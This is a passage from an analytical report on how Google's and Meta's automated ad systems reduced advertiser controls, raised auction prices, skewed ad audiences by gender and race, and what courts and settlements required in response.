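Google's notice was patchy. The company blocked new campaigns with the older settings on 3 August and emailed advertisers about the migration on 5 August without mentioning the block. It explained the block to software developers a week later. The migration ran through the whole of September, and two neighbouring campaigns might have changed three weeks apart, so results for the whole month mix old and new settings. Google did add a timestamp showing when each campaign changed, which developers can look up through its programming interface.

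Whether the extra searches are worth having is still in dispute. Ervin reports that advertisers outside retail get 7 percent more conversions, or conversion value, at a similar cost when they use all three AI Max features instead of search matching alone. Matching is on in both cases, so the comparison doesn't help an owner decide whether to turn it off.

The less favorable figures should also be read with care. According to PPC Land, a study of more than 250 retail campaigns in November 2025 found that AI Max returned about 35 percent less per ad dollar than the older match types. Some gap is to be expected, because a shop buys its best searches first and those it adds later usually return less. But a drop of a third is large enough that a shop with thin margins would want to decide for itself whether to accept it. The article also cites a test in which 99 percent of AI Max impressions led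 to no conversions. That figure means very little, because if 5 percent of the people who see a search ad click it and 5 percent of those buy something, 99.75 percent of impressions lead to no sale even in a healthy campaign.

### Meta turns exclusions into preferences

Meta, by contrast, removed detailed targeting exclusions on 21 January 2025. These had let advertisers keep ads from people with particular interests. The teapot shop might have used one to avoid showing ads to coffee enthusiasts. Meta justified the change by saying that campaigns perform 22 percent better without exclusions. Because advertisers can no longer add exclusions, they can't repeat the comparison themselves.

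In October 2025 Meta weakened placement exclusions by letting up to 5 percent of a campaign's spending go to an excluded placement if its software predicted better results. PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90%* (2026) notes that the 5 percent applies to each exclusion separately. If the shop spends $50 a day and has excluded six placements, as much as $15 a day could still go to them.

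Meta's own account confirms the 5 percent figure. PPC Land reports that the setting was on for Sales and Leads campaigns unless advertisers opted out, but Crochat (2025), in *Introducing Limited Spend on Excluded Placements in Marketing API*, told developers that Meta would not turn it on for advertisers who manage campaigns through their own software. Those advertisers could still exclude a placement completely and got the 5 percent version only if they asked for it.

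So the same exclusion could have different effects depending on whether the owner used Meta's website or a program. Google's defaults for AI Max also give more automation to people who use the website. Advertisers with their own software tend to be larger, and a small shop is less likely to have anyone who reads the settings.

PPC Land's *Meta pushes spending 5% on excluded placements for sales and leads campaigns* quotes an advertiser who complained that "budget control for clients just got way harder." Meta answered that a little spending on a doubtful placement is better than none. That is reasonable if an advertiser excluded the placement because it looked expensive, but not if the advertiser had promised a client that no ads would run there.

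Ten months later Meta began to remove the exclusions. Loomer (2026), who trains Meta advertisers, reported on 20 August that the controls for placement, platform, device and operating system were disappearing. The evidence was thin at first, because PPC Land's report five days later relied on a practitioner who hadn't seen the change personally, and Meta's help pages still described manual selection that week.

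Meta has since documented the change in revised guidance. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance*, reports that the controls are gone for campaigns aimed at sales, leads, app promotion or engagement. Campaigns aimed at awareness or traffic still have them, though Hutchinson expects them to lose the controls too. Meta is making the change gradually, so two advertisers with identical campaigns may have different options for a while.

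Meta points advertisers to value rules instead of exclusions. These rules raise bids for chosen people or placements, or lower them by up to 90 percent. Suppose Meta's software would bid $10 per thousand views on Audience Network, Meta's collection of other companies' apps and sites. With the full reduction it bids $1, and the ad still runs wherever every rival bids less. The shop gets fewer of these views, and only the ones other advertisers wanted least.

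The same arithmetic limits how far the owner can correct a bad prediction. If the optimizer predicts that a click on a placement is worth 50 cents and it is actually worth 5, a 90 percent cut corrects the bid. But if the click is worth nothing, perhaps because people tap the ad by accident while playing a game, the shop still pays up to 5 cents for it even after that cut.

An owner could also easily miss that Meta applies only the first value rule that fits. Suppose the shop's first rule raises bids by 50 percent for women over 50, who buy most of its teapots, and its second cuts bids on Audience Network by 90 percent. When a 60-year-old woman opens a game on Audience Network, only the first rule applies, so the shop bids 50 percent more for a placement it was trying to avoid. Putting the Audience Network rule first would fix this.

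Meta's value rules don't cover every placement. PPC Land counts 21 placements on Meta's help page, while *Meta Removes Placement Exclusions* (Nirav R., 2026) lists seven choices in the value rules: feed, stories and reels on both Facebook and Instagram, and Audience Network as a whole. An owner can't, for example, lower the bid for ads in Facebook's search results.

Advertisers can still fully exclude a short list of placements, including Audience Network and the right-hand column on Facebook, but only for a whole ad account. A bank can therefore keep all its ads off Audience Network, but a retailer that wants to keep only its ads for children's tea sets off it would need a second account.

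Loomer (2026), in *What Does the Removal of Placement Control Mean?*, argues that losing placement control matters far less than it sounds and that advertisers should have been using value rules all along. Loomer has a point about price. If a click from Audience Network is worth a third as much to the shop as one from Instagram, a value rule can lower the bid by 67 percent to match, while a ban would exclude clicks worth buying at the lower price.

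In a documentation table that compares its settings, Meta tells developers to use audience controls, rather than value rules or audience suggestions, when they must comply with regulations. Audience controls are firm limits on who can see an ad. A financial firm whose rules forbid certain placements needs a similarly firm limit on where its ads appear, and only the account-level list provides one.

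Meta is also loosening device limits. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's API v27 may add catalog products to new ads by default*, reports that from 4 November new sales campaigns aimed at particular devices reach more widely by default. The change applies first to the latest version of Meta's programming interface, then to older versions about 90 days later. Google, by contrast, had added device targeting to Performance Max a year earlier.

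The change also makes Meta's adoption figures harder to interpret. According to PPC Land, Meta's guidance treats an ad set with no placement exclusions and no device limits as identical to one that uses Advantage+ placements. An advertiser who can't exclude anything therefore meets that condition without choosing to. If Meta reports another jump in Advantage+ revenue in 2027, some of it may come from advertisers who lost the option to set exclusions.

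### Responsibility for what the software makes

While advertisers lost some of their controls, Meta and Google changed their terms to make advertisers responsible for the results. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, reports that Meta's new terms took effect on 30 October. At the time, agencies were complaining that Advantage+ had added links, translations and AI-made images to ads without anyone opting in, and one agency, Exverus, pulled ads that were already running. Google's terms have made advertisers accountable for automatically generated content since July 2026.

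It is fair to hold an advertiser responsible for an ad it approved. Here the owner may first see the ad after customers do, and deleting it then doesn't help those who already relied on it. Google could ask for approval first. Its systems made roughly 70 million pieces of ad material across AI Max and Performance Max in the last quarter of 2025. Spread over a million advertisers, that is about 70 each, or fewer than one a day. Large retailers would have many more to review, but a teapot shop could probably check its own quickly.

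### Why some tools came back

Google attributes channel reporting and campaign-level negative keywords to customer demand, calling the first "a top-requested feature" and the second "much-requested". AdExchanger describes five years of advertisers pleading for information. Their complaints surely mattered, since Google built roughly what they had asked for. But advertisers representing a quarter of revenue had also objected to looser matching, and Google removed their ability to refuse it.

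One difference is that advertisers could leave Performance Max. A retailer who disliked it could return to ordinary Search and Shopping campaigns, and AdExchanger writes that Google had to weigh how much to disclose against the risk that advertisers would drop the product. Advertisers could avoid close variants only by switching to another search engine with far fewer users, because Google had changed every exact match keyword at once. Meta's placement change is also hard to avoid because it applies to whole categories of campaign, and most advertisers who want sales can't sensibly choose awareness as their objective instead.

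A less flattering explanation fits the dates about as well. Google released the channel report only after more than a million advertisers had adopted Performance Max. By then many had built their budgets around it, so a disappointing report was less likely to drive them away. If Google waited for that reason, Meta might bring back some placement controls once advertisers are used to working without them. The public record isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

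Google's quickest concession came eight weeks after it announced the end of Dynamic Search Ads, when it postponed their removal. It also let advertisers resume creating them, PPC Land reports. Eight weeks is fast compared with five years, but postponing a change is a much smaller concession than abandoning it.

Competition from other platforms doesn't explain much. Microsoft let advertisers block up to 10,000 websites per list in August 2025, and in December Amazon added ways to exclude types of content, but Meta still removed its placement controls. Small rivals can offer better controls without putting much pressure on a company whose ad revenue is growing by 25% a year, because advertisers go where the customers are.

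The antitrust case's effect on these changes is hard to judge from their timing. Google announced the beta for campaign-level negative keywords a month after the August 2024 ruling, and the new reports in April 2025, while the court was hearing arguments about remedies. Google may have wanted to look responsive. But it made its first concessions in February 2023, before the trial began, and the case was mainly about search distribution and search ads, not how much Performance Max reveals about spending on YouTube.

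The case did not restore the two tools at the center of the court's findings on keywords. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to make Google bring back strict exact match or share more search data with advertisers.

Ordinary regulation of advertisers has probably done more to preserve firm limits. Alcohol sellers must be able to set a minimum age, and a lender licensed in one state must be able to keep its ads out of others. Age and location are the limits that Advantage+ still treats as binding, and Google mentions regulatory requirements as a reason for adding age controls to Performance Max. A platform that turned these limits into suggestions would lose customers who can't legally advertise without them. The owner of the teapot shop can't cite any such law when asking to stay out of Facebook's search results.

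## Prices set by the party that does the bidding

The owner of the teapot shop has some say over which searches the shop's ads appear on, but none over the rules that turn a bid into a price. Google writes those rules and collects the payment when somebody clicks the ad. If the shop uses Smart Bidding, Google also chooses the bid, so it acts for the buyer while running the auction and selling the ad space.

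Google has a reason to keep its customers happy, because a shop that loses money on ads will buy fewer of them. But this restrains Google only if advertisers notice when prices rise and can advertise elsewhere. In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had raised the price of search text ads for years by adjusting its auction, without fear of losing advertisers. Meta also bids on its customers' behalf, runs the auction and collects the payment, but far less is public about how it sets prices.

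### How the auction sets a price

Google ranks text ads by a score called long-term value:

score = bid × predicted click rate − correction.

The predicted click rate is Google's estimate of the chance that this person will click the ad. Multiplying it by the bid gives roughly what Google can expect to earn from showing the ad once, so an ad with a low bid can win if people are likely to click it. The correction adjusts for things such as the ad's quality, and the examples here leave it out.

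The winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have beaten the runner-up. Suppose the teapot shop bids $2.50 and its ad has a click rate of 0.20. The runner-up bids $3.00 with a click rate of 0.10, which gives a score of 0.30. To match that score, the shop needs a bid of 0.30 / 0.20, so it pays $1.50 per click.

One of the methods the court examined is "squashing", in which Google narrows the gap by raising the runner-up's click rate in the calculation. If Google raises that rate from 0.10 to 0.14, the runner-up's score becomes 0.42 and the shop pays $2.10. That is 40 percent more for the same click, although neither advertiser has changed its bid and people are no more likely to click the runner-up's ad. The shop's owner sees only the new price, because Google doesn't report the runner-up's bid or click rate.

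Squashing can also cost Google money. If Google shows the shop's ad 100 times, about 20 people click, which brings in $30 at the old price and $42 at the new one. But if the shop had bid only $2.00, its score would be 0.40, and with squashing the runner-up would win with 0.42. The runner-up would pay $2.86 for each of about ten clicks, or less than $29 in all, compared with $30 from the shop without squashing. Google therefore has to test how much squashing to apply.

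Google has also used a randomized auction, in which it sometimes swaps the top two ads if their scores are close. Suppose Google can swap them whenever the lower score is at least 70 percent of the higher one. With a bid of $2.00, the shop scores 0.40 against the runner-up's 0.30, or 75 percent, so it can lose a first place it would otherwise have won. The shop has to bid about $2.15 to rule that out.

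The swap rewards advertisers for bidding more than they need to win. Their higher bids raise prices for others, because each bid can set the price for the ad above it. According to the court's findings, the measured effect on prices was about 5 to 6 percent.

Looser keyword matching also raises prices by bringing more advertisers into each auction. Suppose the runner-up in the example sells only kettles and is in the auction because Google treats "kettle" as close enough to "teapot". Without that bidder, the shop would pay only enough to beat the next ad, or Google's minimum price.

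### Keeping increases within the noise

Click prices constantly fluctuate as rivals' bids and shoppers' habits change. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounts that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations, or "noise".

This works because a single advertiser has so little data. Suppose the shop's average click price normally varies by about 10 percent from week to week, and a change to the auction adds 5 percent. The formula for the size of a lift test also gives the number of weeks the owner would need:

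2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 5)² ≈ 63.

The owner would have to compare 63 weeks before the change with 63 weeks after it, and much else would have changed in that time. Google can compare auctions under the old and new rules on the same day, across a very large number of advertisers.

According to the 2024 findings, about half of the gains from price increases lasted. If a change first brought in an extra $6 for every $100 of ads, about $3 of that would last. Five such changes, each leaving prices 3 percent higher, would raise prices by about 16 percent in total.

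The court also found that 85 percent of advertisers blamed price changes on themselves, their competitors or the season. These are sensible guesses, since all three affect prices, but an advertiser who wrongly blames a competitor may bid more to keep first place, which adds to the increase.

### Google's defense

Google defended its higher prices by arguing that the quality of its ads made clicks worth more, which can be true. A shop that pays $1.00 per click and sells to 5 percent of visitors spends $20 per sale. If better ads raise that share to 6 percent and the price to $1.05, it spends $17.50 per sale. The shop in the squashing example was also getting its clicks for half of what its rival had offered, so Google could argue that $2.10 was closer to what the clicks were worth.

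In a competitive market, a company that improves its product can't simply keep the gains, because rivals will offer something similar for less. The court concluded that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level", without fear of losing advertisers. Google also took care to keep the increases from being noticed, which better ads don't explain, though they may explain why advertisers were willing to pay the higher prices.

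### Price changes under automated bidding

The court's pricing findings don't settle whether automated bidding makes such increases harder to notice. The way the bidding works suggests that it does.

An owner who leaves a manual bid at 60 cents all month can rule out a change in the bid as the reason for a higher click price. Under Smart Bidding, the bid changes with every auction, so if the average click price rises by 5 percent, Google may have changed the auction or the optimizer may have started buying better clicks.

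Owners who use automated bidding also tend to watch the cost per sale, which can hide the change completely. In the earlier example, *n* sales a day cost 0.05 × *n*² dollars in ads. If every click becomes 5 percent more expensive, the shop's daily results change as follows:

| Setting | Sales | Cost per sale | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $720 budget, no target | 120 → 117 | $6.00 → $6.15 | $720 → $720 |
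| $10 target, no effective budget limit | 200 → 190 | $10.00 → $10.00 | $2,000 → $1,905 |

With a target, the cost per sale stays the same. The owner sees ten fewer sales a day and may well blame the season.

The target still protects the shop. The shop spends less in total, so Google earns less from it than before. But if the owner responds by raising the target to $10.50, the shop gets its 200 sales again for $2,100, and Google earns more than it did originally.

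Automation could also have made price changes easier to spot. Google has the data to tell the owner that similar clicks cost 5 percent more than last month, but it has little incentive to do so.

Google's economic expert, Mark Israel, told the court that advertisers work out their bids by experimenting or by using automated bidding, so he didn't see how notice of auction changes would alter their bidding. Jerath replied for the government in *Rebuttal Testimony of Prof. Kinshuk Jerath, Ph.D* that advertisers base their bids on the auction rules and that automated bidding doesn't remove the need for disclosure. Israel is probably right about the bid itself, since the optimizer adjusts to new prices with or without notice. But the advertiser still sets the target and the budget and decides how much to spend with Google, and notice would help with those decisions.

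### Scores, recommendations and defaults

Google also tries to influence the decisions it leaves to the owner. Google Ads gives each account an optimization score from 0 to 100 percent, which estimates how well the owner has set it up. It lists recommendations next to the score, such as a higher budget, a different target or a switch to broad match, and shows how many points each one would add. Meta has a similar feature called an opportunity score.

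A recommendation can be bad advice even when its forecast is accurate. Suppose Google suggests that the teapot shop raise its target CPA from $6 to $7 and correctly predicts 20 more sales a day. The earlier comparison of these targets showed that the extra sales cost more than they are worth to the shop. Following the recommendation would raise both the shop's sales and Google's revenue, and only the owner can know that the change would lose money.

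Not all of the advice leads to more spending. Before the August 2026 change to bid targets, Google's adjustment tool suggested tighter targets that would keep an advertiser's results steady. Dismissing a recommendation also raises the owner's score, just as following it does. A score of 100 percent therefore doesn't show that the owner took Google's advice, or that the ads caused any sales.

The score matters more to agencies because Google requires them to keep it at 70 percent or higher to qualify for its Partner badge, which they can use to attract clients. An agency can meet that requirement by dismissing bad recommendations, but reviewing suggestions its client never asked for takes time, and a busy agency may find it easier to accept them.

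Owners can also let Google apply certain kinds of recommendations automatically, such as new keywords or a switch to broad match. Google then makes changes of that kind without asking each time. This is useful for routine work like removing duplicate keywords. But an owner who turned this on two years ago may now be paying for searches they never chose, and would have to look through the account's history to find out why.

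Defaults require even less from the owner. *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), the ruling on remedies, describes how Google paid billions of dollars to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. The contracts at issue covered about half of all searches in the United States. The court attributed the power of these defaults to habit, Google's brand and the effort of switching.

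Advertisers have more at stake than someone choosing a search engine, so they should be more willing to change a setting. Many opted out of looser matching when they could, and those who did represented a quarter of revenue. But the default still applies to everyone who doesn't check the setting, and Google chooses that default while earning money from the result.

### What the court ordered and refused

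The government asked for four remedies to help advertisers. In September 2025 the court granted one, which requires Google to disclose material changes to its text ad auction.

The court refused to restore strict exact match, although it had found that removing the opt-out harmed advertisers. It objected that more than ten years had since passed. The government had called no advertiser to testify that exact match was still needed. Its only witness on the point was Jerath, who said that it "would be useful". A Google executive testified that automated bidding had largely made it unnecessary. Jerath answered that keyword matching selects the searches, while automated bidding sets the price. He was right to distinguish them, since a good bid on an irrelevant search still buys an irrelevant click, but the court wanted evidence that the option would increase competition.

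The government had also asked for a record of each text ad Google served, including the search, the keyword that triggered it, the price and the ad's position. The court noted that Google already reported all but one of the requested measures, though only as totals for ads people had clicked. It considered the request much broader than the harm it had found, which was Google's 2020 cut to the search terms report. The request also covered "any other metric necessary" to judge an ad, which the court expected to cause endless disputes.

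The court's main reason for refusing was again that the government hadn't shown that more detailed data would weaken Google's monopoly. An executive at Skai, which makes tools for managing search ads, testified that the data could help advertisers move some of their budgets to other search engines. The court didn't think this would change much, because advertisers mostly divide their spending according to each search engine's market share. It did accept that advertisers would benefit from having more data, so the refusal doesn't mean that the data is useless to the teapot shop. The court also rejected a broader right to export data, because the case had never been about that.

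The government did show a direct link between Google's pricing and its monopoly, because secret price increases had helped it earn monopoly profits. But Google objected that reporting every auction change could mean thousands of disclosures a year. Jerath cited earlier testimony by Jerry Dischler, a Google executive, that Google ran about 1,000 experiments a year on the quality of search ads. About 20 percent related to the auction, and only a fraction of those led to a launch, which would mean fewer than 200 launches a year.

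The court left the details to the government and a Technical Committee of outside experts. It suggested they focus on launches and on changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's prices by more than some percentage. Such a threshold could miss the practice the court had described. If it were 5 percent per change, Google could make ten changes of 2 percent each, raise prices by 22 percent and report none of them. A threshold for the total increase over a year would close this gap.

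The final judgment followed in December 2025. It requires Google to report covered changes periodically to the government and the committee, according to the text in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion that month. For each change, Google must show that it has told the public or explain why it doesn't need to. The government can challenge a disclosure it considers inadequate. Google doesn't have to report experiments, but it must disclose any auction changes that result from them. The provision doesn't limit how much traffic an experiment can cover or how long it can last, so some advertisers could still pay higher prices for months without notice.

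The order also covers only the text ad auction, so it probably wouldn't have required notice of the August 2026 change to bid targets, which raised some advertisers' costs through the bidding software. An owner who hands over the bidding can therefore face higher costs from changes to either the auction or the bidding software.

The court also wants advertisers to have more alternatives. Google must supply its text ads to qualifying rivals for five years, so that a new search engine can earn money while it builds its own ad business. Until the rival has built that business, Google will still run the auction for those ads, and the order gives the rival no right to set its own minimum price per click.

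### Progress since the judgment

The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years. The court expected the committee to need about a year to get started. It appointed the first three members in January, but they didn't start work in full until 30 March, after two months of negotiations over their contracts.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) shows that little had happened on auction disclosure by 4 May. The government had briefed the committee's members but had not yet proposed what Google should report. The committee also needed access to Google's algorithms, but the two sides hadn't signed the agreement that would allow it. Google had sent its first draft of the agreement in mid-April. According to the report, rivals would begin receiving Google's ads in late fall 2026 at the earliest.

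Another dispute concerned confidentiality. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed on 20 May, Google asked for its lawyers to see all the outside material the committee considered in forming its recommendations, arguing that it couldn't respond properly otherwise. The government said that companies would be afraid to talk to the committee, and that some had already asked whether Google would find out. An advertiser that depends on Google for most of its customers might also be afraid to complain about higher prices.

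In mid-August, the two sides were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's members and staff, according to a later U.S. Department of Justice filing. In late October, Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's complaint that the government was demanding more than the court had ordered. Google doesn't appear to have made any auction disclosures under the judgment so far.

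Both sides have appealed. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* reports that Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 and is challenging the monopoly finding as well as the remedies. The government and a group of states followed on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

The government's appeal may not directly help advertisers much. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) says it challenges the decision to let Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others. A win could help rival search engines, but it wouldn't restore exact match or the missing search data.

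Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December. The court hadn't set a date by 21 October, when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). If Google gets the monopoly finding overturned, the disclosure order will end too, possibly before advertisers have received any notice.

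## Audiences and placements the advertiser did not choose

Unlike a higher price, which appears on the owner's bill, some harms appear in none of the figures the owner watches, because the goal left something out. Suppose the teapot shop needs an assistant and advertises the job on Facebook to every adult in town. The owner asks for as many applications as $200 will buy, and gets 40. If Facebook showed the ad almost entirely to women, the optimizer still did what the owner asked. But the men who never saw the ad had no chance to apply, and US law prohibits discrimination in the marketing of jobs, housing and credit.

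### Same settings, different audiences

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook's software skews who sees an ad when the advertiser has left the audience open. They wrote ads for eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and ran them for 24 hours with the same audience settings and bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi driver jobs.

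Facebook reported the gender of the people who saw an ad but not their race. To measure race, the researchers uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, with white voters from some media markets and Black voters from others. They then used Facebook's figures for each market to estimate the racial makeup of the audience. In a similar test of housing ads, the audience ranged from 51 to 72 percent Black, depending on the property.

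The job ads ran at the same time and aimed at the same people, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers, which leaves the ads' content as the main explanation for the difference in who saw them. The researchers also made pictures with stereotypically male or female appeal 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all American adults, the audience for the invisible "male" pictures was still about 60 percent men, compared with about 45 percent for the invisible "female" ones. People couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images itself.

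These results describe the researchers' own ads, not all ads for lumberjacks, and Meta has since rebuilt much of its delivery system.

### Predicted interest and the price of attention

When Facebook ranks ads, it multiplies each ad's bid by the estimated chance of a response, as Google does. If the software predicts that men are twice as likely as women to click on an ad for a lumber job, the ad competes for men almost as if its bid were twice as high. The prediction may be right on average, which would be useful for selling teapots. But when the ad is for a job, a woman who would have applied may never see it because other women are less likely to click.

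Prices can skew an ad's audience even when the predictions don't favor any group. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, advertised information about careers in science and engineering on Facebook in 191 countries. They aimed the ad at all adults and initially bid up to 20 cents per click for everyone. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, although women who saw it were more likely to click (0.167 percent against 0.131 percent). The gap didn't depend on a country's scores for women's education or equality.

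Men probably saw the ad more often because other advertisers pay more to reach women. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents overall and were about 5 cents higher for women. At a separate retailer, women who clicked its ads were also more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts. The researchers call this explanation suggestive because they couldn't see the auctions. Men also saw the ad more often on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter.

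The sorted list that explains automated bidding also explains this result. Suppose men and women are equally likely to click on the shop's job ad, but a click costs 50 cents from a man and 60 cents from a woman because clothing companies are also bidding to show ads to women. An optimizer that wants the most clicks buys clicks from men first, and with a small budget it may never buy any from women. Ali and colleagues found this pattern by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The campaigns with the smallest budgets reached audiences that were more than 55 percent men, while those with the largest budgets reached audiences that were fewer than 45 percent men.

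Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for each gender. Facebook rejected the ad because its anti-discrimination rules barred job ads from excluding either gender. In 2019 it also removed targeting by age, gender and ZIP code for housing, job and credit ads. That stops employers from excluding women on purpose, but also from making up for the software's choices. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, spoke to advertisers who were surprised that they couldn't reach a diverse audience even when they tried.

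Later work is consistent with this. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites a 2021 study by Imana and colleagues in which platforms' optimization reproduced gender gaps between occupations regardless of the targeting the advertiser chose. Researchers are still looking for remedies, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses how to reduce skew when demographic data are missing.

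### The 2022 settlement

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads and settled the case at the same time. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to drop a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to build the Variance Reduction System, which corrects the audience while an ad is running.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Meta starts with everybody who fits the advertiser's settings and calculates each group's share of all the ads those people saw in the past 30 days. It compares that with the group's share of the views this ad has had. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

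variance = ½ × Σ |expected share − actual share|.

If men should get 50 percent of the views but get 40 percent, the variance is 10 percent, and Meta would have to move one in ten of all views from women to men to close the gap. Meta takes gender from people's profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

When the gap is too wide, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular people. The software that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of each person to predict which adjustment will narrow the gap, and it isn't given anyone's race or gender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if this succeeds, the result is the same as if Meta had used race and gender directly.

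The settlement sets the share of housing ads that must stay within each limit:

| Variance allowed | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, up to 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Meta can meet these targets without doing what the government wanted, which is the same problem the teapot shop's owner has with conversions. The targets count views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero if the expected split is even. The targets also count every ad equally. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political ads and found that the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving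 most views uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this, but the settlement doesn't rule it out.

### Checking the correction

The settlement also required an outside reviewer. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse, which it pays, and the Justice Department consented. According to a report on the department's website, Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and found a zero percent difference from Meta's figures. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the totals. Guidehouse also received no information about what the system cost advertisers.

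Imana and colleagues tested the system themselves by buying 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. Without the system, racial variance was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs used to measure race. With it, the variance fell below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Gender variance was already below 5 percent in most pairs without the system.

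The improvement may be slightly overstated. The researchers couldn't see the audience mix Meta was aiming for, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the system on. Those ads were therefore likely to land close to the estimate. Still, the system clearly pulled very different ads toward a similar audience.

Ads run with Meta's system on also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, the gap between the two groups narrowed, but both groups saw less of the ad. This loss isn't inevitable, because an alternative called budget-splitting reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

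In October 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). It seems to have much less effect on those ads, for which Meta has no binding targets. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the people who saw the hair-product ad when it had no label, 43 to 44 percent when it was labeled as a housing ad, and 55 to 60 percent when it was labeled as a job or credit ad. That comparison used one ad and three audiences, so it is weaker evidence than the housing result.

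Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's page *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* lists five Guidehouse reports, the last updated in December 2024. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system now that the settlement's term has passed. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that in September Meta still had special rules for housing, job and financial ads. Those rules could remain in place even if Meta stopped adjusting bids.

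### A ruling in the Netherlands

The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads in six countries and found similar patterns. Ads for mechanic jobs were shown mostly to men, and ads for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. Dutch and French organizations then filed complaints. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users.

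According to Dotto (2025), in a CNN report carried by KVIA, the institute ruled against Meta because the company had failed to show that its software doesn't discriminate. The institute also thought Meta should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it. This reasoning puts the burden of proof on the party that has the data, and the complainants didn't have to explain the algorithm. The ruling is an opinion rather than a court judgment, so its practical effect depends largely on Meta.

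### Search ads on other people's websites

A goal can also leave out where the ads run. If a click from a pirate e-book site leads to a teapot sale at the target cost, the optimizer counts it like any other sale, though the shop's owner might be appalled to see the ad there.

In November 2023 the ad-auditing firm Adalytics reported that Google search ads had appeared on sanctioned and pornographic websites. Google gives websites a free search box that can show ads beside its results, and the sites that use it belong to Google's Search Partners network. Marketing Brew's *Google search ads ran on sanctioned and pornographic websites, report finds* (2023) says Google automatically included its search advertisers in this network. According to MediaPost, the marketers at one Fortune 500 company had assumed their ads ran only on google.com.

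Campaign Canada's *Google Brokered Search Ads On Piracy, Porn And Sanctioned Foreign Sites* reports that Adalytics counted about 2,200 sites that appeared to involve piracy or copyright violations, 390 pornographic sites, 197 that appeared to be Iranian, and four that appeared to be on the US Treasury's sanctions list. Together they made up around 8 percent of the partner sites that showed ads. Adalytics' *Does a lack of transparency create brand safety concerns for search advertisers?* lists the US Treasury among the advertisers whose ads appeared on unsuitable sites.

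Eight percent of sites could account for a far smaller share of ads, since few people are likely to visit an Iranian steel company's website and search there for something an American company sells. Dan Taylor, a Google vice president, called the report's claims wildly exaggerated and told Digiday that the search box was a "minuscule" part of the network. He also said Google had found no ad revenue shared with a sanctioned entity, which addresses the charge that advertisers were funding these sites but not the complaint that their ads appeared there.

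Advertisers couldn't settle the dispute from their own accounts. Search Engine Land reports that the Fortune 500 company couldn't get a list of the sites that had shown its ads, so it couldn't tell whether the problem was large or trivial. Advertisers with ordinary Search campaigns could leave the network by unticking a box, but they lost the good sites along with the bad. Performance Max had no such option at the time. In early 2024 Google began showing advertisers which partner sites had carried their ads, and let them exclude sites across a whole account.

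According to AdExchanger, another Adalytics report had alleged six months earlier that video ads sold through YouTube often ran on partner websites in small, muted players at the side of the page. Google disputed that report too.

Part of the trouble with search partners was that Google included advertisers by default, before any software had predicted that the sites would produce sales. A better optimizer wouldn't have fixed that, but a list of the sites would have let advertisers object.

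### Who answers for the result

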